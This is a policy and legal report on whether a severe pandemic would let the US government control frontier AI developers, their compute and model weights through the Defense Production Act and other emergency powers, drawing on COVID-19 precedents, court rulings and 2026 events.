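# Pandemic Emergency Powers and State Control of Frontier AI

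## The question and what state control means

Pandemic emergency powers are the legal powers over people, goods and companies that a government gains, or may use more freely, once an outbreak becomes a national emergency. COVID-19 showed how far these powers reach into private industry in the United States. Two administrations used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and finance private production for national defence, to steer medical supplies and vaccine ingredients. Through Operation Warp Speed, the federal government also funded private vaccine makers and coordinated their work. Since then, a small group of companies has built AI systems that governments fear but also want for science, intelligence and war. It is an open question whether a government in the next severe pandemic would use its emergency powers on those companies and their data centres,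 and how much control it would gain.

The question arose from COVID-19. In *From Shortages to Stockpiles*, James Baker, a former judge who teaches law at Syracuse University, described how the government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against the virus. Baker's *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then applied the lessons to AI. The pandemic had exposed gaps in the law when officials needed it, and Baker wanted Congress to close them for AI before a crisis, by which he meant a war or a rival's sudden breakthrough in AI. The question here goes a step further, because the emergency is the pandemic itself and the government turns to AI in response.

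For some years it was mostly safety researchers and officials with security clearances who thought about a state takeover of AI companies. The idea became a public matter in early 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over military uses of Anthropic's models, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* By October the journalist Spencer Ackerman was calling for outright public ownership, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

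### Developers, compute and weights

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training is a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough machines can run the model without the developer's help. Compute means the chips used to train and run models, the data centres that house them, and time on those machines.

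A few companies control all of this. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates are uncertain (DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere between about 1 and 2.5 million), but there is little doubt that only a few developers operate at this scale.

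The list of companies that own the machines is also short, and it only partly overlaps with the first. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's table of record-holders lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, for a time the world's largest AI data centre, and Anthropic as its user. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. When Epoch AI opened its public database of large data centres in November 2025, 13 American sites accounted for about 15% of the world's compute. A year later, the biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, with an estimated capacity of 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average.

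A government could therefore reach most of the world's AI compute through five companies, and the weights of most of the best models through about as many. Which companies it approached would depend on what it needed. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers, so a health department that needed computers to screen drug candidates might deal only with the cloud owners. Chips and weights alone would not give a state a working laboratory. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by the blogger jhallard, treats tacit knowledge, the know-how that staff carry in their heads, as a limit on what a state could seize.

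### Six degrees of control

"State control" ranges from requiring a company to fill in a form to seizing the company. This report distinguishes six degrees of control, listed roughly from light to heavy, though a government need not follow that order.

- **Duties to report** oblige a developer to tell the government what it is doing and leave the decisions with the company. President Biden's AI order of 2023 worked this way: section 4.2, as the Mercatus Center notes, based requirements to test models and report on them on the DPA. The duties extended to large clusters of compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
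- **Priority for government orders** puts the state at the head of the queue. Under the DPA it takes the form of a rated order, which a company must generally accept and fill before its other work. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes the aim of guaranteeing the Defense Department priority access to computing in a national emergency, as Defense One (2025) reported. Priority is routine for the military and rare in public health. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) counts more than 300,000 rated orders from the Defense Department in 2020 and 34 from the health department.
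- **Allocation of capacity** goes further, because the government also decides what happens to the rest of the queue. A cloud company with a rated order serves the state first and sells what remains as it likes. Under allocation, an official could reserve half a data centre for vaccine research and settle which other customers keep their machines. Baker names cloud storage and computing power as things an administration might want to allocate in a security crisis. He also thought, in 2021, that the executive branch had hardly used the power since the Korean War.
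- **Restriction of training or release** stops a developer from doing something it wants to do, or limits who may use the result. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.
- **Direction of what is built** means that officials tell a developer what to make or how its systems must behave. The closest AI example is a threat: in February 2026 the Pentagon spoke of using the DPA to force changes to Anthropic's terms of service. In a pandemic, direction might be an order to train a model on viral genomes, or to lift the safeguards that block questions about pathogens when the person asking is a government virologist.
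- **Ownership** gives the state shares or assets, and becomes nationalization when the company or its assets pass into state hands. Washington already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026, The Cairo Review reports, President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI developers.

In the June 2026 restriction, the government exercised a great deal of control without owning anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, in or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not explain the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. CADE's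 *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless switched both models off for all its customers that day to be sure of complying, while calling the government's decision a mistake. By its own account, it was recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

This had limits. Anthropic kept its weights and staff and argued with the government in public, and the restriction proved temporary. Still, it took only a single letter to impose a restriction for which a majority shareholder might have needed a board meeting. Ownership without control is also possible, so a share register is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI*, a newspaper essay of November 2026, mentions proposals that would separate the two. "Golden shares" would give a government a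 veto where public safety is at risk, and publicly held non-voting shares would pass AI profits to citizens without giving them a say in the company.

### Soft nationalization

In 2024, researchers at Convergence Analysis, an AI governance group, used this distinction between owning a company and making its decisions to forecast what they called soft nationalization. They argued that the US government would gradually gain control over private AI developers through a growing set of policy levers, while leaving the companies privately owned. The thirteen groups of levers they described include resident inspectors, security clearances for researchers, caps on compute and government seats on company boards. They expected officials to use more of these levers as national security concerns grew, with a full takeover as the last resort.

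The Convergence researchers thought it unlikely that Washington would gather frontier research into one state-run project. They were responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* had predicted such a project on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. American officials tend to believe that private competition keeps the country ahead of China, and would hesitate to abolish it. The industry had also grown too large to absorb easily. It had attracted more than a trillion dollars of private funding, and several developers were closely integrated with companies worth over a trillion dollars each, whose shareholders would resist a takeover. The most important reason is that the government would not need to own the developers. If reporting rules, licences and contracts get officials what they want, ownership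 would add little except lawsuits and the expense of paying staff.

An early reader of the thesis raised the best objection, which was that these reasons treated AI as a normal technology. Trillion-dollar valuations and legal obstacles matter a great deal to a moderately worried government, but they would matter much less to one that saw AI as a mortal danger, or as the technology that would decide which state dominates the century. Such a government would find the money and the legal theory, and would end up with full nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. The researchers replied that this alarm would probably build over two to five years. In the meantime, officials would try lighter forms of control, and whether they went further would depend on how well those worked.

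That reply is somewhat weaker in a pandemic, since an outbreak can take a government from calm to emergency within weeks. But haste also favours the forecast of softer control. An official with weeks to act will use existing powers and working companies, because buying a developer is slow and risks driving away its staff. The objection seems strongest for a shock that convinces leaders that private control is itself the danger.

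So far, events fit the soft version better than the hard one, but only loosely. In June 2026 The Cairo Review judged that soft nationalization was already under way. It expected visibility to come first, then conditions on training and release, then integration with defence and intelligence work, with seizure left for a crisis or for the failure of everything else. But that month's executive order offers developers a voluntary 30-day route for showing models to the government before release and rejects licensing. Axios, in an article that Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI leaders beg* (2026), found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly asked for oversight. Control had grown mainly through improvised orders, like the one on Fable 5, and through what companies thought officials expected of them.

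The term "soft nationalization" can also be too broad, as its proponents conceded when readers raised the point. Inspections and government contracts are common in many industries that nobody calls nationalized, and a duty to report, taken alone, is regulation. The term is useful only where controls together give the state a real say over what a developer trains, releases or builds.

### The argument in five premises

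The route from a pandemic to lasting state control of AI has five steps.

1. A severe pandemic opens legal powers over private industry.
2. Those powers reach frontier developers, their compute or their models.
3. A government fighting the pandemic would want to use the powers on AI.
4. It would command the companies rather than contract with them.
5. The control would outlast the emergency.

Each step can fail, and the failures leave different things standing.

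If the pandemic gave the state no power that mattered, the state might still take control of AI, since the order on Fable 5 rested on export-control law, which requires no outbreak. But the pandemic would not explain that control, except perhaps by increasing public support for it, and anyone worried about state control would do better to study national security law.

If the powers exist but do not reach AI, the government can command vaccine plants and glove factories but not the models. It would then need a new law from Congress or the companies' voluntary cooperation. A partial gap in coverage looks more likely than a complete one. Baker had no doubt that the DPA applies to AI in general, but he listed a dozen unsettled issues, including whether a company must accept a government contract for something it does not ordinarily make. A court could hold that the act covers rented computing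 time but not retraining a model. The government would then have the power of priority and perhaps of allocation, but not of direction.

A government with no motive to control frontier AI would leave its emergency powers unused. Legal authority is poor evidence of intent. Baker suspected, for example, that the allocation power is so broad that presidents and their advisers hesitate to use it. In this scenario, the pandemic passes with little effect on the AI companies beyond some new customers in public health.

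If the state used contracts instead of commands, the conclusion would change more subtly. The state would be a large buyer, with a buyer's influence, and the developer would keep the right to refuse. But the difference between a contract and a command is one of degree. Baker observed that the Biden administration seemed to have got most of what it wanted from vaccine makers through consultation and priority contracts, without having to invoke the broader power of allocation. A company that signs because it expects to be ordered to comply if it refuses has not contracted entirely freely. A workable test is whether the company could have refused without legal penalty and can leave when the term ends.

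If every step holds except the last, the state gains real control for a limited time, but the claim that a pandemic permanently changes who governs AI fails. Temporary control could still matter a great deal if the emergency came during months when AI was advancing fast. Some of it would also be hard to reverse, because outsiders could hardly check whether a government had kept a promise to delete its copy of a model's weights.

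A chain of five steps is less likely to hold than it seems. For illustration, if each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 33% chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and emergency control without the final step has about a 40% chance. The estimates should also differ by degree of control. The steps are fairly easy to grant for reporting duties and priority on rented compute, but much harder for ownership, where the law, the motive and the need for compulsion are all in doubt. Arguments on this subject often go wrong by using evidence for lighter forms of control to draw conclusions about heavier ones.

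### The countermeasure case and the AI-assisted attack case

The plausibility of the middle steps depends on what AI has to do with the disease, and two kinds of pandemic affect that plausibility differently.

In the countermeasure case, the government wants to use AI as a tool. A countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, test or other product for use against a disease or biological attack. Officials hope AI will help find one sooner, forecast the spread of infection or keep supplies moving. They want more computing time and fuller access to the best models, so the relevant degrees of control are priority, allocation and perhaps direction. These are close to the DPA's purpose of getting things made and delivered. The government probably wouldn't need to go as far as command, because developers would have strong financial and reputational reasons to help voluntarily.

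In the AI-assisted attack case, investigators know or suspect that an AI system helped someone make the pathogen. The government first needs to learn what happened and prevent a repetition, so it wants the developer's records, limits on who can use the model and others like it, and assurance that nobody can steal or copy the weights. Its motive for taking control is strong, and a contract makes little sense because the company may face ruinous liability and the state is asking it to stop selling. The legal step is less certain, because powers designed to increase the supply of a product are poorly suited to withdrawing one. The government might use export controls or criminal law instead.

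The soft forecast also comes closest to failing in this second case. Of the three scenarios the Convergence researchers used to illustrate their thesis, only the one about biology involved a high degree of government control. A start-up's AI technique for vaccine design turns out to make bioweapons easy to develop, so the US government buys the company, takes over its staff and bans similar private research. Even then, the government takes over only one small firm, and the large developers stay in private hands. The Cairo Review also lists a catastrophic biological incident among the exceptional conditions under which outright nationalization becomes conceivable.

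A real pandemic might not stay in one category. Investigators can take months to establish where a pathogen came from, and suspicion may fall on an AI system long before there is proof. A government could then demand more time on a company's models for government scientists in the same week that it cuts off the public's access to them.

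## The legal powers that a pandemic opens in the United States

American law only partly supports the first premise, that a severe pandemic opens legal powers over private industry. The three main emergency declarations that officials can make in a pandemic mostly release money and staff and allow exemptions from ordinary rules. The power to command industry comes mainly from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which the president can use without declaring an emergency. A pandemic still matters because it gives the government a reason that courts are likely to accept, and because Congress tends to provide new money.

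### The three declarations

| | Public health emergency | National emergency | Stafford Act declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 319, Public Health Service Act | National Emergencies Act of 1976 | Stafford Act of 1988 |
| Who makes it | The health secretary | The president | The president, usually at a governor's request |
| Main effect | Grants, contracts, flexible staffing and deadlines | Activates standby powers in other laws | Disaster money and federal coordination |
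| How it ends | After 90 days, unless the secretary renews it or ends it sooner | After a year, unless the president renews it; earlier by presidential order or an act of Congress | No fixed term; the disaster agency closes the incident |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 to May 2023 | March 2020 to April 2023 | March 2020 to May 2023 |

The health secretary's finding affects private companies the least. It lets the department spend from an emergency fund, which Congress has often left nearly empty, and lets states reassign staff whose wages come from federal health programmes. Together with a declaration by the president, it also lets the secretary waive some Medicare and Medicaid rules for hospitals. It does not let the secretary order a factory to make anything. Two separate declarations by the secretary matter more to the makers of countermeasures, though neither compels them to act. One allows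 the emergency use of products that regulators have not fully approved, and the other, under the PREP Act of 2005, protects the makers from most lawsuits over injuries.

Declaring a national emergency grants no powers by itself. The president must also name the statutes whose powers the declaration will activate. There are more than a hundred such powers, most of them irrelevant to disease. The best known come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president block or regulate dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest, provided the threat comes largely from abroad. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over radio stations and other devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, with compensation for the owners. Lawyers disagree about how much of the internet this could cover.

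Congress meant to keep control of these emergencies, and the 1976 Act let the two chambers end one without the president's approval. But in 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot make law without presenting it to the president. Congress therefore needs a joint resolution to end an emergency. The president can veto that resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

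The Stafford Act releases disaster money and puts the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of coordination. It distinguishes emergencies, which the president can define broadly, from major disasters, which the Act describes mainly as natural catastrophes such as storms and earthquakes. Before 2020, it was doubtful whether a disease could be a major disaster. President Trump approved major disaster declarations for COVID-19 in every state, which gives a future president a precedent.

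### How a pandemic becomes national defence

The DPA covers only action that promotes the national defence, but Congress has defined that term very broadly. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, quotes the current definition, which includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, and emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003.

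The DPA covers pandemics mainly through emergency preparedness. Title VI of the Stafford Act covers measures to reduce the effects of a "hazard" on civilians, and a hazard may be a natural disaster or an accidental or man-made event. Natural disasters include any other catastrophe that causes substantial injury, so a natural outbreak, a laboratory leak and a deliberate release can all qualify. A deliberate release also fits under homeland security, which the DPA defines to include preventing terrorist attacks and limiting the damage from them. None of these provisions requires a declared emergency.

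Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that the definition keeps expanding and that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilisation into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Plenty of evidence supports the complaint. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) mentions deliveries of baby formula among past uses, and in April 2026 President Trump found that natural gas pipelines and storage were essential to national defence. But a disease that is killing large numbers of people is much closer to civil defence than either of these. A company that challenged a pandemic order by arguing that the definition had been stretched too far would probably lose. It would have a better chance if it argued that the particular thing the government wanted had little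 to do with the disease.

### Priority and allocation

Both powers come from section 101 of the Act, in Title I. The president can require that contracts promoting the national defence take priority over others, and can make any person he or she finds capable of the work accept such a contract. The president can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary or appropriate.

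The priority power works through ratings. Suppose the health department needs enough of a chemical to make a million doses. It places an order that carries a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is mandatory. The supplier must move the order ahead of any unrated work that would delay it. If the supplier needs glass vials from another firm, it must pass the rating on, and the vial maker must do the same with its own suppliers. A rated order can therefore reach companies that have never dealt with the government. Ratings have two levels, DO and DX, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders.

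The Commerce Department's regulations divide allocation into three kinds of order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. An allotment limits how much of something anyone may use for a given purpose. A directive tells a company to do something or not to do it. Although the Act exists to increase supply, the regulations expressly allow directives that stop or reduce production of an item or move a facility from one use to another. Any such order would still have to promote the national defence, and officials have so little experience with allocation that its limits remain largely untested.

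Before the government can control how a material reaches the general public, the president must make two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting normal distribution badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. President Trump made both findings for medical resources in March 2020.

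The protection that section 101(b) gives companies depends on how it is read. The Congressional Research Service describes the two findings as a condition on any use of Title I, but the text requires them only for control of "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". An ordinary rated order for one company's product does not control general distribution, and the Pentagon could hardly place hundreds of thousands of such orders a year if each one needed a presidential finding about scarcity. The subsection also mentions only materials, while the allocation power extends to services and facilities. This difference could matter for rented computing time.

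The Act also does not authorise wage or price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution. No official can use Title I to make a private person help with chemical or biological warfare work without special authorisation from the president or an official the president has designated.

### Who gives the orders, and when a company may refuse

The president usually leaves rated orders to cabinet departments. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama issued in 2012, divides the Title I powers among six of them. Agriculture handles food and farm supplies, Energy all forms of energy, Transportation civil transport, Defense water, Health and Human Services health resources, and Commerce everything else. "Health resources" covers drugs, devices, supplies, and the services and equipment needed to treat or prevent illness. A general-purpose data centre would more naturally fall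 to Commerce, so a health secretary who wanted one would probably need that department's help or a new order from the president. For civil emergencies, the Homeland Security Secretary must also determine that the programme in question serves the national defence.

Under Commerce's rules, a company must reject a rated order if it cannot deliver by the required date, but it must then offer the earliest date it can manage. It must also reject an order that would delay rated work of equal or higher standing that it has already accepted. Beyond that, it may refuse for a few reasons:

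- The buyer will not accept the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no outside orders for it in two years.
- Accepting the order would break another rule or order under the Act.

A company ordinarily has ten or fifteen working days to answer an order, depending on the order's rating. If the order responds to a disaster already under way, the government can demand an answer in as little as six hours.

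The second reason on the list bears on one of Baker's unsettled issues, whether a company must accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily make. For now, the regulations let it refuse. This protection is weaker than it seems, because the statute covers anyone the president finds capable of the work, and a department can rewrite a regulation much faster than Congress can amend a law. The regulations also leave room for argument over what counts as the same service. A company might call a special version of its standard product for one agency a different service, while the agency would call it a minor variation.

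A person who wilfully disobeys an order under the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the prison term is a serious risk for its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and disobeying that would be contempt. If a company complies with an order, section 707 protects it from damages for any resulting acts or failures, including claims by its other customers.

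Officials can get priority for government work by telephone, without issuing a formal order. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines after officials pressed it to put Vietnam War work first, and in 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that informal government demands could excuse the delay. A company that wants to put government work ahead of other customers' orders can therefore do so at fairly low risk.

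### Money, information and agreements

Title III lets the government make or guarantee loans, buy goods, commit to buying them, and pay subsidies to expand production. The president usually has to determine that industry cannot meet a need without help and notify Congress. Purchases, commitments and subsidies that total more than $50 million for one shortfall require an act of Congress.

A declared national emergency does expand the president's powers under this part of the DPA, by allowing the president to waive these requirements. But the president can also waive them without a declaration, on finding that a shortfall would severely impair national defence. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents use the waiver fairly regularly. Biden used it in February 2023, and Trump used it in each of his energy determinations of April 2026. The practical limit on Title III has been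 money. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic in a single 2021 law. The Pentagon's request for 2027 alone was about $30.4 billion.

The government has also recently begun using Title III to buy stakes in companies. In July 2025 the rare-earths company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which positioned the department to become its largest shareholder. Company filings cite section 303 of the DPA as the authority. Section 303 gives a general power to "make provision" for purchases and other incentives, but it does not mention shares. The legal basis for buying a stake is therefore thin, and it depends on the company's willingness to sell.

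Title VII of the DPA lets the president collect information. Officials can use regulations, subpoenas or other means to require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Biden's 2023 AI order relied on this power for its reporting requirements. The government must keep confidential information secret in most cases. Officials only have to need the information to administer the Act, so this is the easiest DPA power to use against a company that makes nothing the government wants to buy.

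The same title allows competing companies to plan together. Rivals who divide up customers or coordinate production ordinarily risk prosecution under antitrust law, but Section 708 gives them a defence if they act within a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and monitored. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. During COVID-19, FEMA used such an agreement to share information among makers and distributors of medical supplies. In June 2026 President Trump invoked the power for munitions. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes an assistant defence secretary who wanted the companies' collective wisdom on supply problems. According to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*, the arrangement took nine months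 to prepare. A pandemic agreement would have to be ready sooner to be of much use in the first wave.

### Seizure and compensation

Title II of the original 1950 DPA let the president requisition equipment, supplies, materials and the facilities needed to make them. The president could do this only if the need was immediate and other means of meeting it had been exhausted, and the owner was entitled to just compensation. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, and only three of the Act's seven original titles remain. Under the current Act, the government can move its orders to the front of a company's queue and redirect the company's capacity, but it cannot take the company or its property.

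Other statutes do allow seizure, but for narrower purposes. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president place a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme, and take possession of the plant if the owner refuses. A vaccine for the general public would not meet that condition. To seize a company in a pandemic, the government would therefore need a military purpose or new authority from Congress.

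Whatever statute the government uses, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A company that fills a rated order at its usual price has little to claim. By contrast, in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken a coal mine by occupying it to avert a wartime strike, and owed the company for a resulting operating loss. The compensation requirement also covers movable goods, as the Court confirmed in a 2015 case about raisins, and trade secrets, which it recognised as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A model's weights would plausibly qualify as trade secrets under *Monsanto*.

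Customers who lose their place in the queue do much worse. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's whole output, and one buyer, Omnia, lost a valuable contract for some of that steel. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had frustrated the contract without taking it. Under allocation, many of the losses might fall on buyers in Omnia's position.

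Having to pay compensation makes seizure expensive for the government but seldom prevents it. An owner normally sues for money in the Court of Federal Claims after the seizure, by which time the government may have had the property for years. If a company's value depends on its lead over competitors, its fair market value on the day of the taking could be very hard to calculate, and paying that amount would not restore the lead.

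### An Act close to its expiry date

Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, and in September 2026 extended it again for only ten weeks. The text of H.R. 6500 in the Congressional Record (2026) moves the Act's end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The House took up this text, the Senate's version, on 1 September, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records that the president signed the bill the next day.

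By 3 December Congress had not passed a longer extension. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* reported that the House's annual defence bill, which passed by 216 votes to 212 in July, would renew the DPA through 2031. In the Senate, an attempt to open debate on the defence bill failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, well short of the 60 it needed. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* attributes the failure to Democratic objections to the war with Iran and to the size of the budget. On 30 November CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap funding law seemed inevitable, and the White House suggested one that would last until 31 March. Such a law could also extend the DPA, as H.R. 6500 did. But The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec.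 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that there was no agreement by 3 December, the defence bill was still pending, and a Democratic Congress was due to take over in January.

The government could manage a lapse in the DPA, though with some difficulty. The law last expired in October and November 2025, and before that from October 1990 to August 1991. The earlier gap spanned the Gulf War, when the Pentagon could fall back on older military procurement laws, but a health department has no equivalent. Four sections of the DPA never expire, including the protection from customers' lawsuits and the rules for voluntary agreements. If a pandemic began during a lapse, the government could still coordinate companies through voluntary agreements, but it could not issue a new rated order for medical supplies until Congress acted, which would probably happen within days.

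The more ambitious proposal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to none in April 2026. It would extend the Act to September 2031 and add public health emergencies to the definition of national defence. It would also restrict Title I, so that the government could use its powers only to address a national emergency declared by the president, a natural disaster under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency under section 319. The health secretary's finding of a public health emergency, which today gives no command over industry, would become one of three grounds for such command, and the only one that doesn't require the president to act personally.

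The scope of the three conditions is disputed. The Congressional Research Service reads them as a limit on all of Title I's priority powers. But the House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) inserts them in section 101(b), beside the two findings, where they limit only control of the general civilian market. This second reading seems better, and it would let the Pentagon and the health department keep issuing ordinary rated orders in normal times. The bill would still narrow those orders by deleting the words "or appropriate", so that an order must be necessary to promote the national defence. It would also limit control of the civilian market to one year, which the president could extend by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress.

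The bill would expand some of the government's powers in a pandemic and limit others. It would remove any doubt that disease counts as national defence, and raise the maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also cap any government stake under Title III below 15% of a company's shares and end the emergency waivers for Title III. The words "used to address" may matter most for the present question. Presidents have kept dozens of national emergencies in force at once, so the government would never have difficulty citing one, but a company could still argue that an order to it did nothing to address that emergency. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published a draft amendment to the defence bill that begins with the same restructuring of the Act, so parts of the reform may yet pass in the defence bill.

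### What the courts have refused

Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists, but they do examine the powers that the president draws from it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on no specific statute, only on his powers as president and commander in chief. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he could not seize the mills without authority from Congress.

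In *Youngstown*, the government's lawyers argued unsuccessfully that the DPA's requisition power, then still in force, was too cumbersome for the crisis. Justice Jackson wrote in his concurrence, which later courts have treated as the main guide, that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action contradicts what Congress has decided. A president who seized an AI company today without a statute would be in a worse position than Truman in one respect, because Congress has since let the DPA's seizure title expire. The government would reply that by letting the law expire, Congress became silent on seizure and did not prohibit it. Even so, under *Youngstown*, a seizure based on presidential authority alone would probably fail in court.

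The disputes of the COVID-19 years were about existing statutes. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act lets the government make rules to stop disease spreading between states without declaring an emergency. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used it to ban landlords from evicting tenants who could not pay, reasoning that evicted people move and carry infection. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), six Supreme Court justices let a lower court's ruling against the ban take effect. The section mentions fumigation, disinfection and the destruction of infected animals, and the majority thought that a ban covering at least 80% of the country's counties was nothing like these measures. They also asked whether the CDC's reading would let it make manufacturers supply free computers so that people could work from home.

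That hypothetical closely resembles a public health order for computing power. It suggests that section 361 would not support such an order, however useful the computers might be, because almost anything can indirectly affect the spread of disease. The ruling matters less for the DPA, in which Congress explicitly gave the president power over production.

In 2024 the federal appeals court that hears compensation claims allowed landlords to sue over the CDC's eviction ban as a taking of their property, even though the CDC had lacked authority to impose it. The government can therefore end up paying for an unlawful emergency order even after a court has ended it.

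Two Supreme Court decisions on vaccines, both issued on 13 January 2022, show how much it can matter whether a rule fits the purpose of the power used to issue it. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*, the Court voted six to three to block a rule from the Labor Department's workplace safety agency. The rule told employers with at least 100 staff to require vaccination or regular testing, and it covered about 84 million workers. The Court reasoned that the agency could regulate the dangers of work, but that most of these workers faced COVID-19 at home and at sports events as much as in the office. In *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court voted five to four to allow a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that take Medicare and Medicaid money. It reasoned that protecting patients was a normal part of the health secretary's job and that the rule was a condition of federal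 funding.

This pair suggests that a government trying to change a company's behavior should attach conditions to funding where it can, and act through the agency whose ordinary work the order most resembles. A health department rule on viral research would stand a better chance than a general rule on software from the same department.

In the most recent ruling, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on most of the world, relying on the statute's power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in relying on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or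 political importance. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought that an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

Three justices applied the major questions doctrine to an emergency statute, and three others reached the same result without it. That division makes it risky to predict that the doctrine would defeat a novel use of emergency powers on AI. All six read the statute's verb closely. Declaring an emergency had made IEEPA's powers available but had not enlarged them. For the DPA, this close reading favours orders to prioritise and allocate, because Congress used those words. It is much less favourable to an order that uses "allocate" to rewrite a product or punish a company for its policies.

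The government held the steel mills for less than two months before it lost in court, but the eviction ban lasted for most of a year and the tariffs for about as long. A company with a strong case against an order might therefore have to obey it throughout the worst of a pandemic, unless a judge agreed to suspend it during the case. Judges are cautious about doing that when the government says that lives depend on the order.

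## What the United States ordered companies to do during COVID-19

In spring 2020, President Trump publicly attacked General Motors and 3M, but neither company challenged its DPA order in court. General Motors was already doing what its order required, and 3M reached a deal with the White House within four days. Elsewhere in the COVID-19 response, the government likewise bought mostly from companies that wanted to sell, although the DPA would have let it compel them.

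The fullest count is in *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It lists 73 priority ratings that agencies placed on contracts and orders between March 2020 and September 2021. Of these, 25 were for ventilators, masks and similar supplies, nearly all in the first four months. The other 48 were for tests, treatments, vaccines and the supplies for them. Agencies placed 58 ratings in 2020 and only 15 in the first nine months of 2021, although Joe Biden had promised as a candidate to make full use of the Act, as Baker recalls.

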